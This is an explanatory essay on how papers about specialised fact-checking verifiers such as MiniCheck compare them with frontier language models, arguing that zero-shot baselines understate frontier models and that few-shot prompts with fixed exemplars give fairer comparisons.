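# Few-shot prompted frontier language models as baselines for specialised verifiers

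## What a comparison between verifiers measures

A verifier is a model that checks text, usually text written by another model. It might decide whether a sentence in a summary agrees with the source document, whether a step in a mathematical solution is right, or whether a reply breaks a safety rule. Researchers build verifiers in two main ways. They train a fairly small language model for one checking job, which makes it a specialised verifier (some papers prefer "detector" or "classifier"), or they instruct a frontier model, one of the most capable general language models available at the time, to give a verdict.

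Papers that introduce a specialised verifier often report a frontier model's score as a baseline for judging the new system. An accuracy of 75% is impressive if the best alternative gets 60%, but not if a frontier model with a simple prompt gets 85%. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how the researchers prompted the frontier model, and in several well-known papers they gave it instructions but no worked examples.

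### One document, one claim

In the simplest version of the task, the verifier receives a document and a claim, and returns 1 if the document supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a specialised verifier that is often used in comparisons, gives an example from an interview transcript. One speaker, Lin, says some airlines will describe many factors as out of their control, such as weather and now labour problems. Another speaker, Trippler, accepts the excuse about weather but rejects the one about labour. The claim to check is that some airlines argue weather and labour problems are beyond their control, but experts disagree.

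The claim contains four smaller facts, and one of them is false, though the claim sounds fine on a quick reading. Nobody in the transcript disagrees with the airlines about the weather, and Trippler concedes that point. The right answer is therefore 0. To reach it, a verifier must separate the facts that the sentence combines and connect remarks from two speakers.

Labelling this claim also requires a judgement call. A lenient reader could take "experts disagree" to mean that experts reject the airlines' excuse as a whole, and would pass the claim. The people who label a dataset have to settle such cases one way or the other, and the rule they follow, which often nobody writes down, is the dataset's label convention. A model can understand the transcript perfectly and still lose a point by applying a different convention.

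One use of verifiers is scoring how factual a model's answers are. Software splits a long answer into short facts, and the verifier checks each fact against retrieved documents. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 facts each, with five documents to check per fact, or 130 to 205 checks per biography. Verifiers also filter outputs. A system can generate several answers to a question and discard those that fail the check, or keep only the one with the highest score.

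The remaining large use is in training, where the verifier's verdict becomes a reward. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that score a model's answers for factual support and then train the model to prefer the better-supported ones. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a small trained model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, which feeds the reward. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a trained reward model that compares answers with reference answers, in place of a rule-based checker. An error here does more damage than a wrong number in a table, because the model being trained learns from it. Training also needs a very large number of verdicts, which is the main reason people want small verifiers.

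### Fine-tuning, zero-shot and few-shot prompting

The standard terms come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on labelled cases of one task, which changes its weights. According to the GPT-3 paper, this usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of cases; the original MiniCheck models used up to 35,000. A zero-shot prompt contains instructions but no worked examples. A few-shot prompt adds a small number of worked examples with their answers, called exemplars, and leaves the weights unchanged. In 2020 "few" typically meant 10 to 100, as many as would fit in GPT-3's short input window. Studies of verifiers tend to use fewer.

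For the airline claim, a zero-shot prompt might ask the model to decide whether the document supports the claim and to answer "supported" or "unsupported". That prompt doesn't specify how strict to be when the document supports only three of four facts. A few-shot prompt could include an example with another document, a claim with one unsupported fact out of four, and the answer "unsupported". This gives the model evidence of how strict to be without stating a rule. A fine-tuned verifier has had thousands of examples to learn this from, but it learned the convention of its training data, and the test data may follow a different one.

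The GPT-3 paper calls the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, such as asking a person for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash. The person may know every record and still produce the wrong table, because the request doesn't specify what the table should include. The paper also presents fine-tuning and the various kinds of prompting as different problem settings, with different trade-offs between accuracy and the amount of task data required. A results table that compares a fine-tuned verifier with a zero-shot frontier model mixes two of those settings. That can be reasonable, but the reader needs to know why the researchers did it.

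### Balanced accuracy and macro F1

Most comparisons of verifiers report one of two metrics, which can rank the same systems differently. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for two judges (the paper's word for verifiers) that flag replies breaking a safety rule. Only 83 of the 1,000 replies in the test set were violations.

| | Violations flagged | Violations missed | Acceptable replies passed | Acceptable replies flagged |
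|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 20 | 784 | 133 |
| Judge B | 47 | 36 | 848 | 69 |

Plain accuracy is of little use here because a judge that passed everything would be right 91.7% of the time and would never catch a violation.

Balanced accuracy is the share of violations that the judge flags, averaged with the share of acceptable replies that it passes:

$$\text{Judge A: } \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{63}{83}+\tfrac{784}{917}\right)=0.81 \qquad \text{Judge B: } \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{47}{83}+\tfrac{848}{917}\right)=0.75$$

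The judge that passes everything gets 0.5, the same as a coin flip.

Macro F1 starts from a separate F1 score for each label. For a given label, F1 is twice the number of correct uses of that label, divided by that same quantity plus all the errors of both kinds. For Judge A this gives

$$F1_{\text{violation}}=\tfrac{2\cdot 63}{2\cdot 63+133+20}=0.45 \qquad F1_{\text{acceptable}}=\tfrac{2\cdot 784}{2\cdot 784+133+20}=0.91$$

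and macro F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.68. The same arithmetic for Judge B gives 0.47 and 0.94, so a macro F1 of 0.71. Judge A wins on balanced accuracy and Judge B wins on macro F1, with the same replies and the same verdicts.

The disagreement comes from the unequal class sizes. There are about eleven acceptable replies for every violation, so even a modest false alarm rate produces more false alarms than real catches, which sharply lowers F1 for the rare label. If both judges kept their error rates but the test set had 500 replies of each kind, Judge A's macro F1 would rise to 0.81 and Judge B's to only 0.74, so Judge A would again score higher. Balanced accuracy would not change. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, proves more generally that changing the mix of classes can change macro F1 but does not affect balanced accuracy, which Opitz calls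 macro recall.

Collot and colleagues conclude that balanced accuracy is the better metric for choosing a judge, at least when the aim is to compare how often different models misbehave. In their simulation, choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best of three judges 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro F1. A moderation team that has to read every flagged reply might still reasonably prefer Judge B, which raises 69 false alarms, compared with 133 for Judge A.

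Scores from different papers should not be subtracted from one another if they use different metrics. For example, *MiniCheck* uses balanced accuracy, while Seo and colleagues use macro F1. Even two macro F1 scores may not be comparable, because some papers compute the metric with a second formula that first averages precision and recall over the labels. Opitz notes that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5.

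### Three questions and the baselines they need

A comparison between a specialised verifier and a frontier model might be meant to answer any of three questions, and papers don't always make clear which one.

The simplest question a comparison between verifiers can answer is which system is the most accurate. Answering it requires the strongest available version of every rival, including the best existing specialised verifiers and the frontier model with the best prompt the researchers can find using a development set (labelled examples kept apart from the test set). If exemplars help on the development set, they belong in the prompt. A zero-shot score measures the frontier model's accuracy with only one set of instructions, so beating it can't establish that the new verifier is more accurate than the frontier model at its best.

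A comparison can also measure which system is best at a given cost. Someone who needs 200 checks per answer, over millions of answers, may not want a model that is three points better but a hundred times more expensive. The relevant baselines are then other cheap systems: small general models with good prompts, and earlier specialised verifiers of similar size. Cost estimates should include the exemplars, since they lengthen the input on every call. A few-shot frontier model is still worth including in the table because it shows how much accuracy the buyer gives up to save money.

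The hardest question to answer is whether training added anything that a prompt could not. A frontier model is the wrong baseline for this, because it differs from a 7-billion-parameter verifier in size and in all its earlier training, so a win or a loss against it is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning. Comparing the verifier with its own base model before fine-tuning isolates that effect. The base model should be given a zero-shot prompt and then a few-shot prompt, ideally with exemplars from the fine-tuning data.

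*ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), an entry in a shared task on verifying claims about numbers, compares a Llama model given only instructions with a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a much smaller text classifier. It doesn't include a Llama model prompted with a few exemplars. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of any gain from fine-tuning required the full training set and how much the model might have achieved with just three or four examples.

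### The argument over examples

The best reason to include a few-shot baseline is that a zero-shot one tests two abilities at once, whether the frontier model can judge the claim and whether it can guess the label convention. A specialised verifier has had thousands of chances to learn some convention. If it beats a frontier model that had none, it may be the better checker, or the frontier model may just have lacked that information, and readers can't tell which from the scores. Exemplars supply some of that information and take only an afternoon's work. Seo and colleagues suspect that examples raised the scores of nearly every model they tested because it is hard to cover the edge cases with instructions alone. People who commission work from human annotators commonly give them a demonstration too, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* points out, so giving the model examples is not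 special treatment.

Few-shot prompting can improve accuracy greatly. In *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark for African languages, three examples raised AfriqueQwen-14B's accuracy from 34%, close to random guessing, to 77%. Three examples can't have taught the model much about the subject matter. More likely, they showed it what kind of answer the task called for. If so, the 34% was not a fair measure of its ability to check facts.

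Few-shot prompting is also the obvious thing to try before training anything. OpenAI's prompting guide recommends starting with zero-shot, then trying few-shot, and fine-tuning only if neither works. Google Cloud's documentation page *Include few-shot examples* recommends examples as a way to make prompts more reliable. A paper that goes straight from a zero-shot prompt to a trained verifier has skipped this easier step, so it hasn't shown that training was necessary.

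Other parts of machine learning give some reason to worry about skipped steps. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 36 prediction tasks from papers in leading science journals, each of which had proposed a new deep learning method. They asked Claude Opus 5 to write a reasonable baseline for each task, with no pretrained weights and a 30-minute limit on an ordinary processor. The baseline matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 36 tasks. The model could usually see the published score, which may have helped a little. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that 67.1% of the papers it examined on models for network-shaped data reported at least one result for an existing method that was significantly worse than a value already in the literature. One such result was enough for a paper to count, and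 neither study covered verifiers, but together they make it hard to assume that authors will find the best version of a competing method unprompted.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory book, treats a baseline as an experimental control and recommends tuning it at least as carefully as the researcher's own method. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) gives much the same advice. But the book also warns against unfair baselines that make a good method look weak. The case against few-shot baselines is essentially that they can be unfair in this way.

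One version of that case appeals to what developers do. *From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025) examined 2,163 prompt templates from open-source applications and found examples in only 19.9% of them. If most developers write no examples, a zero-shot score better predicts the performance they will get. However, the data date from January 2024, and the templates cover all sorts of applications, few of which are likely to be verifiers. More importantly, someone seriously considering a specialised verifier can presumably write nine examples. The finding is a good reason to report the zero-shot score, but not much of a reason to omit the few-shot score.

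The objection about information is more serious. Many specialised verifiers are meant to work on tasks that their makers have never seen. *MiniCheck* even uses the same score threshold between "unsupported" and "supported" for every dataset, so that the system can be deployed on new tasks without tuning. If the frontier model's prompt contains exemplars from the dataset under test, it shows that model the dataset's label convention, which the verifier never sees, and the comparison now favours the frontier model.

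The strength of this objection depends on where the exemplars come from. Examples from the test dataset's development split carry its convention, but examples from an unrelated, general source mostly don't. Seo and colleagues used the same nine examples from such a source for all 14 of their datasets, and I find it hard to see that as an unfair advantage over a verifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled cases.

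A few-shot prompt is not always a stronger baseline than a prompt without examples. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) gave five Llama models three examples each and asked them to sort sentences into arguments for, arguments against and non-arguments. In most cases the examples didn't help, and only the smallest model improved on average. The study attributes this to the three examples not being representative enough of the wide range of arguments in the data. OpenAI, as quoted by Simon Willison, recommends trying a prompt without examples first for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers who want the strongest baseline therefore have to compare both prompts on a development set.

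## MiniCheck and zero-shot GPT-4

By early 2024 GPT-4 could check claims against documents about as well as any system available, but running it on every sentence of every answer was expensive. Liyan Tang, Philippe Laban and Greg Durrett wrote *MiniCheck* to show that a model with 770 million parameters could match it for less than 1/400 of the price. Later papers on verifiers adopted their benchmark, and several also followed them in comparing a trained model with a frontier model given instructions but no examples.

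### How GPT-4 wrote the training data

Public entailment datasets, which pair a short text with a statement that may or may not follow from it, were easy to find in 2024, but their items were simpler than the claims language models produce. Datasets of real model errors were expensive to label, and researchers mostly kept them for testing. Tang, Laban and Durrett therefore used GPT-4 to write training examples in which a claim contains several facts and each fact depends on more than one sentence.

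Their first method, claim-to-document, starts from about 400 claims on Wikipedia. According to one of these, more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000. The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts, here the number of people and the capacity of the stadium.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only in combination. One sentence puts the stadium's old capacity at 1,500, and the other mentions a renovation that doubled it.
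3. GPT-4 writes a news paragraph that includes all these sentences but doesn't draw the conclusion. The paragraph and the claim form a "supported" item.
4. GPT-4 writes further paragraphs, each with one sentence missing. Without the renovation, nothing supports the figure of 3,000, so the item becomes "unsupported". A separate check by GPT-4 removes any paragraph that supports the claim anyway, which 53% of them did.
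5. GPT-3.5 merges the facts into shorter claims, one for every possible combination, and each shorter claim gets a label for each paragraph. The paragraph without the renovation still supports the claim about 5,000 people.

The same claim appears with both labels in these items, so a model trained on them can't rely on the claim's wording alone. The labels come mostly from how the items were constructed. GPT-4 answers only easy questions about short texts, because the researchers expected it to make many errors if it judged whole claims against whole documents. In principle, the trained model can therefore become better at the full task than GPT-4, which generated its training data.

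The second method, document-to-claim, starts from real news articles because paragraphs written by GPT-4 don't look much like real documents. It uses about 300 articles of roughly 500 words and divides each one into three chunks. GPT-4 summarises each chunk in a sentence of at most 15 words, which the researchers assume to be accurate, and GPT-3.5 again splits that sentence into facts. Software then deletes one sentence of the chunk at a time, and GPT-4 judges which facts the remaining text supports. The claim is labelled unsupported if the remaining text doesn't support every fact.

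The method also compares each summary with the other two chunks of its article, which may contain the same information in different words. In one article about the Hollywood strikes, the summary of the second chunk mentions a possible loss of $500 million, and the first chunk supports it with an estimate of $400 million to $600 million.

The claim-to-document and document-to-claim methods each produced about 7,000 items. To check their quality, three of the researchers labelled 40 items from each method without seeing the automatic labels, then settled their disagreements. The automatic labels agreed with the settled answers 80% of the time for claim-to-document and 78% for document-to-claim. The individual annotators averaged 85% and 88%, respectively.

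Many of the disputed items had no obvious right answer. One claim is that a woman lived with, and later married, James Ballard in Spean Bridge, but the passage places the couple there only after the wedding. A reader could reasonably assume that they married there too. Whether that assumption counts as support depends on the labelling convention. A fifth of the synthetic labels differ from what three careful readers decided.

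The researchers added 21,000 items from ANLI, an entailment dataset built to be hard for models. They chose items that trained models had got wrong while the dataset was being built, and counted both "contradicted" and "neither" as unsupported. They then fine-tuned Flan-T5-large, an open model from Google, on these and the 14,000 synthetic items, 35,000 in total, to get MiniCheck-FT5. They also trained two smaller versions from other base models.

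Adding both kinds of synthetic items to the ANLI items raised MiniCheck-FT5's balanced accuracy on the benchmark described below from 59.9 to 74.7. Removing only the claim-to-document items lowered it to 72.7, and removing only the document-to-claim items lowered it to 71.5.

A later, separate MiniCheck model has 7 billion parameters. Seo and colleagues report that it was trained on 14,000 ANLI items and 21,000 synthetic items from Llama 3.1 405B, which reverses the two numbers for the earlier model.

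### LLM-AggreFact and the result

For testing, Tang, Laban and Durrett combined ten existing datasets into LLM-AggreFact. Two contain summaries of news articles, two contain summaries of interviews and city council meetings, and four contain sentences or facts from the answers of chatbots and search engines. Of the remaining two, one contains language models' reasoning steps and the other contains claims from Wikipedia with their cited sources. Human annotators labelled every item, and the researchers left out datasets with deliberately inserted errors.

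The test set has about 13,000 items from ten datasets. The average weights each dataset equally, so WiCE (Wikipedia claims), with 358 items, counts as much as ExpertQA (answers to questions from specialists), with 3,702. An eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, was added later and has 16,371 test items, more than the first ten combined.

Several of the original datasets had a middle label such as "partially supported". To give the pooled data a common set of labels, LLM-AggreFact counts these items as unsupported. The share of unsupported claims varies from 10% in one of the news datasets to 77% in the reasoning dataset, which is a good reason to report balanced accuracy.

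Eight general models were tested with the same zero-shot prompt, adapted from Luo and colleagues. The prompt asks whether the claim is consistent with the document, meaning that "all information presented in the claim is substantiated by the document", and requires a "yes" or "no" answer. The table gives the scores and the cost of running each model on the whole test set. AlignScore is the best of the earlier specialised verifiers.

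| Model | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | $107 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7 | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1 | $165 |
| Mistral Large | 73.4 | $90.20 |
| Claude 2.1 | 70.7 | $89.90 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | $0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6 | $4.75 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 67.3 | $7.78 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 66.6 | $10.90 |
| Gemini Pro | 66.2 | $5.24 |

The costs for the general models are what their providers charged. For the specialised verifiers, the researchers timed the runs on their own hardware and priced it at $0.80 an hour, so $0.24 is the price of about 18 minutes on one graphics card. A buyer whose card sits idle some of the time would pay more per check, but the price gap between the two kinds of model is so wide that this hardly matters.

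The averages are nearly tied, but the differences on single datasets are larger. GPT-4 scored higher on six of the ten, with its largest lead on WiCE (80.4 against 72.2). MiniCheck-FT5 scored higher on the other four, with its largest lead on ClaimVerify (74.6 against 67.6), which consists of sentences from search engines' answers. For someone who mainly needs to check one type of text, the score on the most similar dataset is more useful than the average.

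### What the tie with GPT-4 supports

On these ten datasets, a small trained model was about as accurate as GPT-4 with this prompt, and it cost far less. That is enough reason to choose the small model for a buyer who would otherwise have used GPT-4 with a similar prompt.

Exemplars wouldn't have weakened the cost argument and would probably have strengthened it. The average test document has about 570 words, so four exemplars with documents of that length would make every prompt about five times as long. GPT-4 answers in a single word, so nearly all of the bill is for input, and the total would have been roughly $500.

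GPT-4 led MiniCheck by only 0.6 points, effectively a tie, but a gain of two or three points from few-shot exemplars would have given it a clear lead. Exemplars may not have helped that much in 2024, but the paper reports no few-shot score to check this against. In a later test by Seo and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck ranked well below the best few-shot model.

Tang, Laban and Durrett gave GPT-4 no exemplars when they compared it with the trained model, which is somewhat odd because they used exemplars for several other jobs in the same project. The prompt for generating sentence pairs with GPT-4 has four. In one of them, the claim is that about 1,000 fans fainted at a concert, and the two sentences give the attendance as 20,000 and the share of fans who fainted as 5%. The prompt for splitting claims into facts has six exemplars, and the prompt for rewriting claims to make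 sense on their own has three. Other prompts, such as those for summarising a chunk or writing the news paragraphs, have none.

The MiniCheck paper did try other ways to improve GPT-4's score. Splitting every claim into facts and checking each one raised it from 75.3 to 75.6 and doubled the cost to $212. Rewriting claims to stand alone left it at 75.3 and cost $161. So the paper didn't neglect the baseline, but these experiments changed only how the claim was presented, not the instructions for judging it.

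Those instructions state the strict rule about partial support that LLM-AggreFact follows, which is the most important part of the label convention. But GPT-4 still had to guess how much a reader may infer, as with the couple in Spean Bridge, and a few well-chosen examples might have helped with that. The prompt also left no room for reasoning before the answer, and allowing it might have improved GPT-4's performance too.

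The comparison doesn't show what training added to Flan-T5-large either, because the results don't include that model before fine-tuning. The drop to 59.9 without the synthetic items is better evidence, and it doesn't depend on GPT-4's score. It shows that the new data added nearly 15 points to a model already trained on ANLI.

### Does the rule against tuning cover exemplars?

In their main results, Tang, Laban and Durrett used the same cut-off between "unsupported" and "supported" for every dataset, so that the system would not need tuning for a new task. Earlier papers had often made the test easier by picking the best cut-off for each dataset on its development set. Tuning the cut-offs would have raised MiniCheck-FT5's score by only 0.4 points, to 75.1, but it would have raised the score of SummaC-CV, an older verifier, from 62.1 to 71.3. The weak scores of some older verifiers are therefore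 less informative for a reader who has labelled data for one particular task.

The same reasoning rules out exemplars from the dataset under test, which would have given GPT-4 the help that the researchers denied to the specialised verifiers, but it doesn't rule out a fixed set from elsewhere. The same four items from ANLI or from the synthetic data could be used for all ten datasets, with no adjustment for new tasks. Nor would they give GPT-4 information unavailable to MiniCheck, which was trained on 35,000 items from the same two sources. The researchers could have run two fair comparisons, one with fixed cut-offs for the verifiers and general exemplars for GPT-4, and the other with tuned cut-offs and exemplars from each development set. They tested the verifiers with both fixed and tuned cut-offs, but didn't test GPT-4 with either kind of exemplar.

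The best defence of MiniCheck's choice of a zero-shot prompt is probably practical. Few-shot prompting requires someone to pick exemplars, and different picks can give different scores, so a single prompt adapted from earlier work leaves less room for favouritism. But this concern is a reason to publish the exemplars and try several sets. Without those results, readers can't know what GPT-4 would have scored with exemplars.

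### The prompts in other papers

Seo and colleagues argue that few-shot baselines "have often been overlooked" and name four papers besides their own. One is *MiniCheck*. Another is *AmbiFC* (2021, journal version 2024), which presents a dataset of ambiguous claims and, according to Seo and colleagues, tested general models only with zero-shot prompts. The criticism oversimplifies the other two papers.

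The first of these is a benchmark of 733 hard claims about financial tables, contracts, medical abstracts and similar material. Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues (2024) published only zero-shot scores in *CoverBench*, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and the best was 68.9 macro F1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also tried few-shot prompts, with full-length and with simplified examples, but "none succeeded". They suspect that the length of the material was to blame, since an average item has 3,500 tokens (word fragments) and a handful of exemplars would multiply that. They published no numbers from these attempts, so others can't judge how hard they tried or how badly the prompts performed.

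In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier of 0.4 billion parameters on synthetic claims that require several steps of reasoning. Their abstract says it outperforms GPT-4o on LLM-AggreFact, where it scored 77.2 to GPT-4o's 75.9. However, they got 77.2 by choosing the cut-off separately for each dataset on its validation data, which *MiniCheck* avoids. They reasonably point out that commercial products let customers adjust such cut-offs. With a single cut-off of 0.5, their verifier scored 75.6, slightly below GPT-4o.

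GPT-4o scores 75.9 in both comparisons, so only the trained model benefited from the validation data. Lei and colleagues don't print GPT-4o's prompt or mention any exemplars, though a few-shot prompt could have used the labelled validation examples.

Papers that copy scores from a public leaderboard can keep relying on an old prompt for years. In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model that explains its verdicts, and reported 75.7 on LLM-AggreFact, "matching" GPT-4o's 75.9. They copied most of the scores for general models from the benchmark's leaderboard. Their Claude 3 Opus scores match those in *MiniCheck* on all ten original datasets, so they come from the zero-shot prompt of early 2024. Their GPT-4o scores match those in *FactCG* on all eleven datasets, which suggests that both teams took them from the leaderboard and that they come from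 the same prompt.

Bergeron and colleagues gave the models they ran themselves a different prompt and let them reason before answering. One of these, the general model Qwen3-32B, scored 77.6, the highest in their table, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of that lead may come from the prompt and the reasoning, whose effects can't be separated from the model's quality using the table alone. Their most informative comparison is with Qwen3-4B, the model they fine-tuned, which scored 73.8 under the same prompt, so fine-tuning added 1.9 points. As in *MiniCheck*, exemplars were used in making the training data, which two large models filtered with a few-shot prompt.

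In August 2026, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues also complained about missing baselines, but of a different kind. They write in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) that evaluations of fact-checking omit simple baselines, by which they mean old statistical methods, chiefly logistic regression on the words of the claim. These methods show how much a system can achieve without understanding anything.

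Their results justify the complaint. On ClimateCheck, a dataset of climate claims from social media, logistic regression reached a macro F1 of 59.5 without evidence. Llama 3.1 70B scored 44.8 from the claim alone and 32.0 with retrieved documents, many of them irrelevant. A simple method such as logistic regression gives a floor for the scores in a table, while a few-shot frontier model is closer to a ceiling, and a paper can lack either baseline.

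Usmanova and colleagues left out the second kind. They gave their Llama models one zero-shot prompt per dataset and acknowledge that they didn't test other wordings. They used 50 labelled validation items to decide whether the models should reason step by step, but included none of them as examples in the prompt. On another climate dataset, Llama 3.1 70B classified more than 85% of the claims as refuted, when the true share was below 20%. A few examples might correct this bias, and the logistic regression on the same dataset was trained on about 6,000 labelled claims.

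They also warn that label noise alone could explain gaps of less than about five points on their four datasets. LLM-AggreFact is much larger and averages over more datasets, so this limit may not apply to it. But the gaps between trained models and GPT-4 or GPT-4o in *MiniCheck*, *FactCG* and *HalluGuard* range from 0.2 to 1.3 points, which is too small to rank the models with confidence.

Some recent papers do include examples in the prompt. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, inserted false statements into reviews of scientific papers and tested whether verifiers could find them. One part of the study compares three prompts for a general model that retrieves passages from the reviewed paper. The few-shot prompt was the most accurate on single sentences, at 82%, ahead of a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and one that contrasts samples. The prompts also differ in other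 respects, so the examples may not explain all of its advantage. Fine-tuned models still substantially outperformed the general ones, and that finding is easier to trust because the prompted models were given some examples.

The table below lists these papers and *ClaimIQ*, the 2025 shared-task entry on claims about numbers. They are too few and too closely related to give a rate for the field.

| Paper | Trained model | General models | Exemplars for the general models |
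|---|---|---|---|
| *MiniCheck*, 2024 | MiniCheck-FT5, 770M | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and six others | 0 |
| Jacovi and colleagues, 2024 | No new one; two existing entailment classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and others | 0 in the published scores; few-shot attempts failed |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | FactCG-DBT, 0.4B | GPT-4o | Not stated; probably 0 |
| *ClaimIQ*, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B and RoBERTa | Llama | 0 |
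| Bergeron and colleagues, 2025 | HalluGuard, 4B | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others | 0 for Claude 3 Opus; probably 0 for the other leaderboard scores |
| Usmanova and colleagues, 2026 | Longformer and DistilRoBERTa | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 0 |
| Lin and colleagues, 2026 | Fine-tuned Qwen models, 3B to 32B | GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and others | A few, in one of three retrieval prompts |

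## The same models with nine examples in the prompt

In June 2025, Seo and colleagues published zero-shot and few-shot scores for 12 general models, alongside the score of the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on the same items. *MiniCheck* and most of the papers after it had left out this comparison. A prompt with nine examples raised the score of every general model except one. On the datasets' original labels, GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored below MiniCheck without examples and above it with them.

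The main scores need some care to interpret, because the researchers computed them after correcting some of the labels, and general models helped choose which labels to check.

### The test items and the prompt

The test data come from 14 datasets. Eleven make up LLM-AggreFact, and the other three are SciFact (scientific claims with paper abstracts), Hover (claims that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles) and CoverBench (Jacovi and colleagues' benchmark of hard claims).

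Before sampling, the researchers had Llama 3.1 405B read each claim without its document and discard any that nobody could check as written. "Employees have 52 days to accept" is one example because it doesn't identify the employees or the offer. This removed about 42% of the claims, and a test for wording copied from the document removed another 3%. The researchers then drew about 100 items from each of 12 datasets and up to 300 each from CoverBench and Hover, half of them supported and half not. After they deleted some duplicates, 1,749 items remained.

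This test differs from LLM-AggreFact in ways that affect the scores. In a trial on 100 RAGTruth claims, only 15 passed the filter, so the RAGTruth items in the test are an unusual selection. CoverBench and Hover make up almost a third of the test and contain the claims that take the most reasoning, which are the ones MiniCheck handles worst. MiniCheck's overall score would be closer to the frontier models' scores if the test had the same mix of claims as LLM-AggreFact.

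All 12 general models date from 2024 or early 2025. The six closed models are OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The six open models are Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 32B, and versions of the 70B Llama and the Qwen model trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1 to reason at length.

The few-shot prompt has nine examples, three for each of the labels "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory". Each example includes written reasoning that leads to the answer. The researchers took this reasoning from models such as Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, then checked and refined it. Every model received the same nine examples for all 14 datasets, so the prompt couldn't be adapted to any one dataset's label convention. For scoring, the researchers merged "not attributable" and "contradictory"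 into "unsupported" and computed macro F1.

Both the zero-shot and few-shot prompts ask for reasoning before the verdict. GPT-4 could not reason before answering in the MiniCheck paper, so the zero-shot baseline here is stronger. The instructions in the two prompts also differ, so the examples alone may not account for all of the gains below.

### Scores with and without exemplars

The main results are macro F1 scores on ClearFacts, the 1,590 items that remained after the researchers removed ambiguous cases and corrected wrong labels.

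| Model | Zero-shot | Nine exemplars | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.4 | 88.7 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 86.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.1 | 84.8 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.2 | 83.9 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 73.9 | 6.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 81.2 | not tested | |

The few-shot prompt raised GPT-4o's score by four points, about a quarter of the 16.7 points it had left to gain. Other sets of nine examples gave similar scores.

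The effect on the comparison with MiniCheck is larger. GPT-4o's lead grows from 2.1 points to 6.1. Qwen2.5 32B goes from a tie to a lead of 2.7 points, and Llama 3.3 70B goes from 3.1 points behind to 3.6 ahead. A paper that used the zero-shot Llama 3.3 70B as its baseline could truthfully report that a verifier a tenth of its size had beaten it, and readers could not tell that nine examples reverse the result.

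Few-shot prompting made the large models better than MiniCheck, the specialised verifier. But Llama 3.1 8B, which is about as large as MiniCheck, stays more than seven points behind it even with examples in the prompt.

The published tables give different few-shot scores for Qwen2.5 32B. One lists 81.2, but this is the same as the model's zero-shot score elsewhere in the paper. The figure of 83.9 comes from a more detailed table that lists both scores.

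### Gains on different datasets

The breakdown by source is more reliable on the original labels, as explained below. In this table, "AggreFact" combines the 11 datasets from LLM-AggreFact, and each cell gives the zero-shot score followed by the few-shot score.

| Model | AggreFact | Hover | CoverBench | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 71.6 → 78.5 | 75.2 → 81.3 | 66.5 → 64.9 | 93.3 → 89.9 |
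| GPT-4o | 70.8 → 77.8 | 68.8 → 76.6 | 60.2 → 63.9 | 93.3 → 87.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 70.8 → 78.0 | 73.6 → 77.6 | 62.0 → 63.0 | 89.9 → 86.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70.1 → 75.5 | 71.9 → 75.5 | 62.7 → 64.3 | 92.2 → 90.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 → 77.0 | 75.5 → 74.9 | 67.0 → 68.1 | 86.4 → 80.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0 → 66.9 | 62.8 → 66.9 | 51.4 → 56.4 | 88.4 → 85.5 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 77.2 | 73.5 | 52.0 | 86.6 |

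Most of the benefit is on AggreFact and Hover. Scores on some individual datasets changed a lot. For example, the paper's detailed figures show GPT-4o rising from 71.5 to 84.0 on summaries of interviews. Each of these datasets has only about 90 items, so the size of any one change is uncertain.

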